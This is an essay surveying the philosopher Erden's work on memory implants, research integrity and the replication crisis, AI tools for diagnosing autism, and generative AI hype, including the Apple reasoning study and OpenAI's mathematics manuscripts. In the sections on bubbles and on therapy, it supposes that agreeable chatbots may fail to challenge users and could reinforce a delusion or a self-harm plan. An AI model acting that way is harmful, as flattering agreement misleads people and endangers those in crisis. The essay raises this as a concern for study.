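Mo and colleagues leave enhancement out of their review because it lacks ethical consensus, but they think therapy has one. Erden is less sure. In *Memory, identity, and technology*, van der Weij and Erden (2025) argue that developers of memory implants rely on functionalism, the theory that something is a memory because of the job it does in the mind, whatever it is made of. If that is right, a device that does the job of damaged tissue should leave the patient's mental life as it was. Van der Weij and Erden consider the theory too uncertain to adopt uncritically, and argue that material differences between the device and the tissue could change what remembering is like, and so affect the patient's identity and autonomy.

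This worry predates the human trial. *I remember me*, a paper in the proceedings of a 2012 symposium that Erden edited with Mark Bishop, argued against the idea that a neural implant threatens identity no more than a pacemaker does. The trial doesn't resolve the worry, since we can see patients pick out the right picture without learning how remembering feels to them. But people with Alzheimer's disease are already losing memories and may also lose much of their sense of who they are. Even an implant that made remembering feel different might preserve more of the person than the disease would. Van der Weij and Erden have given a good reason to tell patients about the uncertainty and to ask them afterwards what has changed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the implant.

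### Ambition and the replication crisis

Erden took up the problem that ethics guidance does little good if researchers don't want to follow it in her work on NanoBubbles, a project funded by the European Research Council in which researchers study how, when and why science fails to correct itself. In July 2023 she gave a talk called "Ethics practice for science correction: the case of NanoBubbles". Correcting science raises its own ethical problems, because a public accusation of error or fraud can damage a career even if it is mistaken. It is unclear from public sources whether Erden had a formal ethics post on the project.

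Her main publication from NanoBubbles, *Hyper-ambition and the Replication Crisis* (Erden, 2024), concerns research integrity, meaning honesty and reliability in doing and reporting research. It starts from the replication crisis, the finding that many published results cannot be obtained again when someone repeats the study. Erden gives the example of a large psychology project whose members repeated 100 studies and reported in 2015 that they had replicated the results of only 39%. She cites an estimate that the figure should have been at least about 89%.

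Erden thinks "hyper-ambition" is one cause, and perhaps an essential one. She means ambition that dominates people's motives so much that it can override their other values. Ordinary ambition, which means having goals and wanting to reach them, is compatible with integrity. Hyper-ambitious people put their own success first, whether or not they have earned it.

She illustrates this with two imaginary academics, Toni and Sophie, who recently got permanent posts in the same department. Toni cultivates powerful colleagues, leaves struggling students to other people and uses ideas from Sophie's talks without giving her credit. Sophie helps her own students and some of Toni's, finishes work that colleagues have left undone, and plans to thank someone who asked her a useful question. After a year, Toni has three new papers and good prospects of promotion, while Sophie has a draft whose main idea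 Toni has already published.

If their university introduces a code of research integrity, Sophie will probably take it seriously, explain it to her students and perhaps join a committee to improve it. Toni can ignore it, since nobody is likely to notice what she does and she keeps being rewarded. Erden concludes that codes and appeals to conscience work poorly because they are based on the assumption that academics have broadly similar motives. They give conscientious people more work and have little effect on the rest. The problem can also spread, because people like Toni become editors, reviewers and senior colleagues, and younger researchers learn from their example.

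Erden therefore wants universities and funders to change what they reward. She thinks promotion committees should look at how people achieved their success. If someone won a large grant by leaving other work to junior colleagues, the committee should censure this and give the grant less weight. Committees should also value teaching, administration and replication studies more, and rely less on citation scores. Erden would like academics to stop using "ambition" as general praise, because the word makes greed and selfishness easier to disguise. Some Dutch universities have started to broaden their criteria under the Recognition and Rewards scheme, but she expects limited results unless academic values change too.

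Many reformers explain the crisis without referring to anyone's character. Research groups whose habits produce more papers win more jobs and train more students, so weak methods can spread even if everyone involved is honest. These reformers propose rewarding careful work and having researchers publish their plans and data for others to check. Such measures should improve both Toni's and Sophie's research, whatever their motives. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) says that an understanding of why researchers misbehave should inform the response.

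Erden's example fits the reformers' view better than her own. Nothing Toni does in the story would make a study fail to replicate. She takes Sophie's idea, but a paper based on that idea may still hold up. Erden adds that someone like Toni could also cut corners, which is plausible, but an imaginary case can't show how often this happens. She also cites a 2021 interview study in which people said that hyper-ambition could bias conclusions and weaken researchers' integrity. That is evidence of what they believe about ambition. Showing that ambition is an essential cause of the crisis would require testing whether very ambitious researchers' results replicate less often than other people's.

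Erden thinks openness has drawbacks too. Demanding that all work be accessible can count against complicated ideas, as she and Altorf had argued in their article on philosophy at the margin. Researchers can also misuse adversarial methods, in which they challenge one another's claims, to silence critics or take down rivals. These are reasons for universities to promote openness carefully, but they hardly count against publishing data, which helps others find honest mistakes as well as fraud.

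One of the journal's reviewers argued to Erden for better incentives. Large replication projects can bring grants and prominent papers, so funding more of them might give even hyper-ambitious researchers an ethical route to success. Erden agreed that this could be effective, but replied that it might not deal with all the harms, because the problem also lies in the tendencies of people who have flourished under the present system. She is right about the harms in her story, since a grant for replication would not give Sophie her idea back or help the students Toni neglected. But if the aim is just to make published results more reliable, the reviewer's proposal and open methods look like the better place to start.

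Erden's remedies are also largely changes to incentives, but she doesn't want universities to replace one set of scores with another. She warns that academics would soon compete over a measure of collegiality as they now compete over citations. The alternative is to have people judge their colleagues' conduct and reasons, but they can misjudge them. In her story, the senior staff misjudge both women, and Toni has made a point of getting to know the people with power.

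## What does she argue about AI in medicine and generative AI?

Erden's most detailed work on AI in medicine is *Automating autism assessment* (Erden, Hummerstone and Rainey, 2021), which concerns the diagnosis of autism in adults. Her co-author Harriet Hummerstone was head of teaching and learning at a London school. At the time, adults in England waited an average of 361 days from first contact to diagnosis, and those aged 45 to 64 waited 480. Some researchers hoped that machine learning would shorten the wait.

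### What a diagnosis involves

Clinicians often diagnose autism with a structured interview, the ADI-R, which has 93 questions about a person's whole development. The interviewer scores each answer, and someone who reaches the cut-off in all three areas (social interaction, communication, and restricted or repetitive behaviour) receives a diagnosis. Most AI tools for diagnosing autism were trained on the results of questionnaires like this one. Others looked for patterns in brain scans, and developers were planning robot playmates that would track a child's gaze, movement and mood and adjust their behaviour to match.

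Erden and colleagues argue that the scores leave out much of what a good clinician considers. An autistic adult may have spent decades learning to make eye contact, copy other people's gestures and follow social scripts. Psychologists call this masking, and a clinician who misses it may take the person's easy manner as evidence against autism. Non-autistic clinicians may also misread autistic people. Damian Milton named this the "double empathy problem" because each group lacks insight into the other, though people usually blame only the autistic side. A trait can also be both a strength and a difficulty. Sustained concentration may make someone very good at a task, but it may also become a distressing fixation. A tool that records only whether the person finished the task will miss the distress.

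Erden and her co-authors do see uses for AI. Software need not share a particular clinician's prejudices about gender or culture, and developers could add new research to it faster than most doctors can read that research. If they also built in knowledge of masking, the software might identify people whom clinicians overlook. But most of the tools were meant to assist clinicians, so they would not make up for a lack of specialists, and a clinician could still interpret the output in a biased way. Erden and her co-authors concluded that even a partly automated system was some way from being reliable, and that a fully automated one was unlikely in the medium term.

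Their best argument is about the data. If clinicians have overlooked many autistic women who mask, the records list those women as not autistic, and a system that learns from the records will overlook similar women. If developers test it against the same records, they will count each of these mistakes as a correct answer. More data of the same kind won't help. Developers would need cases in which one clinician ruled out autism and another later diagnosed it.

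The objection to simple labels is weaker. Erden and her co-authors cite a review by Fadi Thabtah, who found that most of the datasets sorted people only into autistic and not autistic. People are more complicated than that, but clinicians also have to decide whether to give the diagnosis, and the ADI-R's cut-offs are no more nuanced. A program can at least give a confidence level with its answer.

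### Autism tools since 2021

Developers have made most of their progress with young children, whom the 2021 article deliberately left aside. MDLinx's *AI is diagnosing autism spectrum disorder* names two tools already in use, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. A 2025 review, *AI-assisted early screening, diagnosis, and intervention for autism in young children*, describes a device for children aged 18 to 72 months that relies partly on a caregiver's questionnaire and short home videos. It also covers a screening app that correctly identified 95.5% of autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in 98.6% of the others.

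Despite those impressive figures, the app is not a substitute for a clinician. If 2% of 10,000 children were autistic, the app would flag about 191 of the 200 autistic children and about 134 of the others. Roughly four in ten of the flagged children would not be autistic, so someone would still have to examine every child it flagged.

The accuracy of AI screening also varies between studies, from about 62% to 100% depending on the dataset and setting, according to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a 2026 review. Some developers are cautious about their own systems, which the researchers in the University of Plymouth's *AI model offers accurate and explainable insights to support autism assessment* call "early prototypes".

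Clinicians' judgements are also an imperfect standard. A 2025 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours*, reports continuing concern about how reliably clinicians score the ADOS-2, a widely used test in which they observe a person's behaviour. This strengthens the case for better tools but makes the tools harder to evaluate, since a program that disagrees with a clinician may be right.

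In 2021, Erden and her co-authors wrote that AI had no scope for the discursive, contextual analysis that a diagnosis requires. That claim is now outdated, because current language models can take a long life history, ask sensible follow-up questions and discuss what a combination of traits might mean. This doesn't show whether they can recognise autism in an adult who masks, and neither does the research on toddlers.

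### What patients might lose

Erden also wrote a chapter with Rainey and A. Resseguier, a colleague from SIENNA, for a Springer reference work on AI in medicine. The University of Twente lists it as published online in 2021 and in print in 2022. They discuss familiar topics, including the promise of greater efficiency and precision and the risk of bias. More distinctively, they worry about what patients may lose when AI replaces an established way of working, especially the relationships central to health care, an objection that would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake.

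It is in some tension with the autism article, which treats face-to-face meetings partly as a source of error. Both can be right, because a meeting may be a poor way to detect autism but a good way to explain it to someone. An adult who has just been diagnosed may want to go back over school, work and family life with a person who understands what the diagnosis means. But a patient who waits 480 days has no relationship with a clinician during that time. Patients would benefit if software shortened the wait and left clinicians more time for that conversation.

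### Bubbles and replication

In July 2026 Erden and four colleagues held a half-day symposium at the AISB's convention at the University of Sussex, which followed a day celebrating Boden's life and work. They linked two worries, that computer science may have its own replication crisis and that AI may be a bubble. In AISB's *Hype, Promise, and Speculation*, they use "bubble" in two senses. A financial bubble forms when investors value something above its worth in a way that cannot last. An epistemic bubble forms when like-minded people listen mainly to one another and resist correction. The organisers thought AI enthusiasts might be shutting out critics in this way, and that agreeable chatbots might not challenge their users' opinions.

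Erden's own talk was called "Bubbles, crises, and harms: the promises of GenAI". GenAI is short for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Only the talk's abstract is public, and it names her case studies without describing them. She begins by comparing the development of generative AI with the replication crisis, and draws from this reasons for much more scepticism about what the systems can do, the methods behind them and the data they learn from. She then considers harms in mental health care and the arts, and ends by asking whether generative AI is artificial intelligence at all. She finds "multiple failures in definition, form, content, and application" and wants people to know the technology's limitations, though she doesn't tell them to stop using it.

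The comparison works well for scientists who use these models in their research. Psychologists discovered their replication crisis by repeating one another's studies. Outsiders usually can't rebuild a commercial model, because the company keeps the training data and much of the method secret. If the company changes or withdraws the model, researchers may be unable to repeat even their own experiments.

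It is less convincing as a reason to doubt that the models work. Doctors can show in a trial that a drug helps patients before anyone knows how it works, and people can test a model on thousands of tasks without seeing its training data. Secrecy makes it hard to explain a failure or predict the next one, but people can still count how often a model fails.

Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem either, as another talk at the symposium showed. Adrian Gavornik, Katarína Marcinčinová and Marek Havrila examined a series of five follow-up papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Researchers had reused shared code, passing its errors from one paper to the next, and their results agreed because they came from the same faulty program. Gavornik and his co-authors therefore distinguish rerunning someone's code from building the method independently, which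 is slower but can expose a mistake.

### The accuracy collapse and the 722 manuscripts

To support her doubts about AI's capability, Erden cites a report that the accuracy of AI models collapses once problems become complex enough. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

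The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones both kinds failed completely. Just below the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of room to continue.

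A long Tower of Hanoi puzzle mostly tests whether the solver can avoid mistakes over many moves. Plenty of people who understand it perfectly would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since length alone doesn't explain why the models cut their reasoning short. Still, they tested models from early 2025, and Erden cited the experiment in mid-2026 as evidence of a limit on generative AI in general.

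Three months after her talk, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. They addressed 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who have long experience of computer-checked proof, wrote after the release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

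This settles the question of capability. A research proof can require a long chain of dependent steps, and the model produced such proofs for problems that mathematicians had left open. Some models may still fail at a long enough puzzle, but that is no longer much evidence about whether they can solve hard problems.

Erden's complaint about transparency still applies. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI maths release*, OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the papers. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't run the model on the same problems, find out what it learned from or measure how often it fails. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and will improve the citations and explanations in future releases. These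 steps towards openness help people to use the results, but reveal little about how the model produced them.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result. The three withdrawn papers resemble Gavornik's case on a small scale, because one contained the sign error and the other two relied on that paper's construction.

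### Harm in therapy and the arts

The mathematical results have little bearing on Erden's argument about harm. A proof is unusually easy to trust, whatever its source, because anyone with the training can check it line by line, and a mistake injures nobody in the meantime. A person who asks a chatbot for help during a mental health crisis can't check the answer this way and may act on it right away.

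The symposium's remark about agreeable chatbots suggests one way this could go wrong. A therapist sometimes has to question what a patient believes, but a system that tends to agree could strengthen a delusion or a plan for self-harm. A more capable model might detect the danger sooner, or it might be more persuasive. Only studies of patients can show which effect is larger, and they should compare chatbots with the care, often none, that those patients would otherwise get.

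Erden counts the arts among the fields where generative AI puts livelihoods at risk, but this is in tension with her argument that the technology is "found wanting practically", since illustrators would have less to fear from a system that drew badly. Both claims can be true, because some clients will accept poor work if it is cheap, but artists will probably lose more commissions as the models improve. Her argument about livelihoods would be stronger if it didn't depend on the systems being bad. The same is true of any complaint that a company trained its model on artists' work without asking them, since that is no less objectionable when the pictures are good.

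### The name "artificial intelligence"

Erden ends by asking whether generative AI meets the criteria for artificial intelligence. The question is odd because she had criticised attempts to settle whether machines are creative by listing criteria. The abstract doesn't say which criteria she has in mind. Researchers have called chess programs and theorem provers AI for decades, and by that standard a language model plainly qualifies. If the term requires something like a human mind, most of what the AISB has studied since 1964 doesn't qualify either.

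She and her fellow organisers argue more convincingly that the name "AI" raises expectations, including those of investors, more than a description of the parts would, such as "large language model" or "transformer". A hospital manager might well ask harder questions about a "text prediction system" than about an "artificial intelligence". Researchers could test this by describing the same product to two groups and using the word "AI" with only one of them. The organisers seem to consider the matter partly open, since they also listed the effect of the name among the questions for speakers.

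The name "artificial intelligence" can't fully explain people's expectations, though, because the field has had it since the 1950s, while expectations have risen and fallen several times. The recent change was mainly in what the systems could do. The proposal that people change how they talk is also closer to conceptual engineering than to Wittgenstein.

Among Erden's listed publications, *Turing and the real girl* (2012), which she wrote with Rainey, comes closest to being a paper about the habit of attributing human traits to machines. The title probably alludes to *Lars and the Real Girl*, a 2007 film in which a town treats a man's doll as his girlfriend. Erden and Rainey take no side on whether machines can think, but they argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee agency or personhood, and that successfully imitating people would not establish that a machine was intelligent or an agent.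 In their view, agents recognise one another through relationships, which depend on being able to communicate in a shared language.

In 2012 this was a reason to expect people would not recognise a machine as an agent, since hardly any machine could hold a conversation. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, and some treat them as friends. If recognition were enough to make something an agent, those chatbots would be on their way to becoming agents. The example of the film's doll suggests it isn't enough, but in that case anyone who denies that chatbots are agents needs another reason, and Erden and Rainey's account of recognition doesn't provide one.
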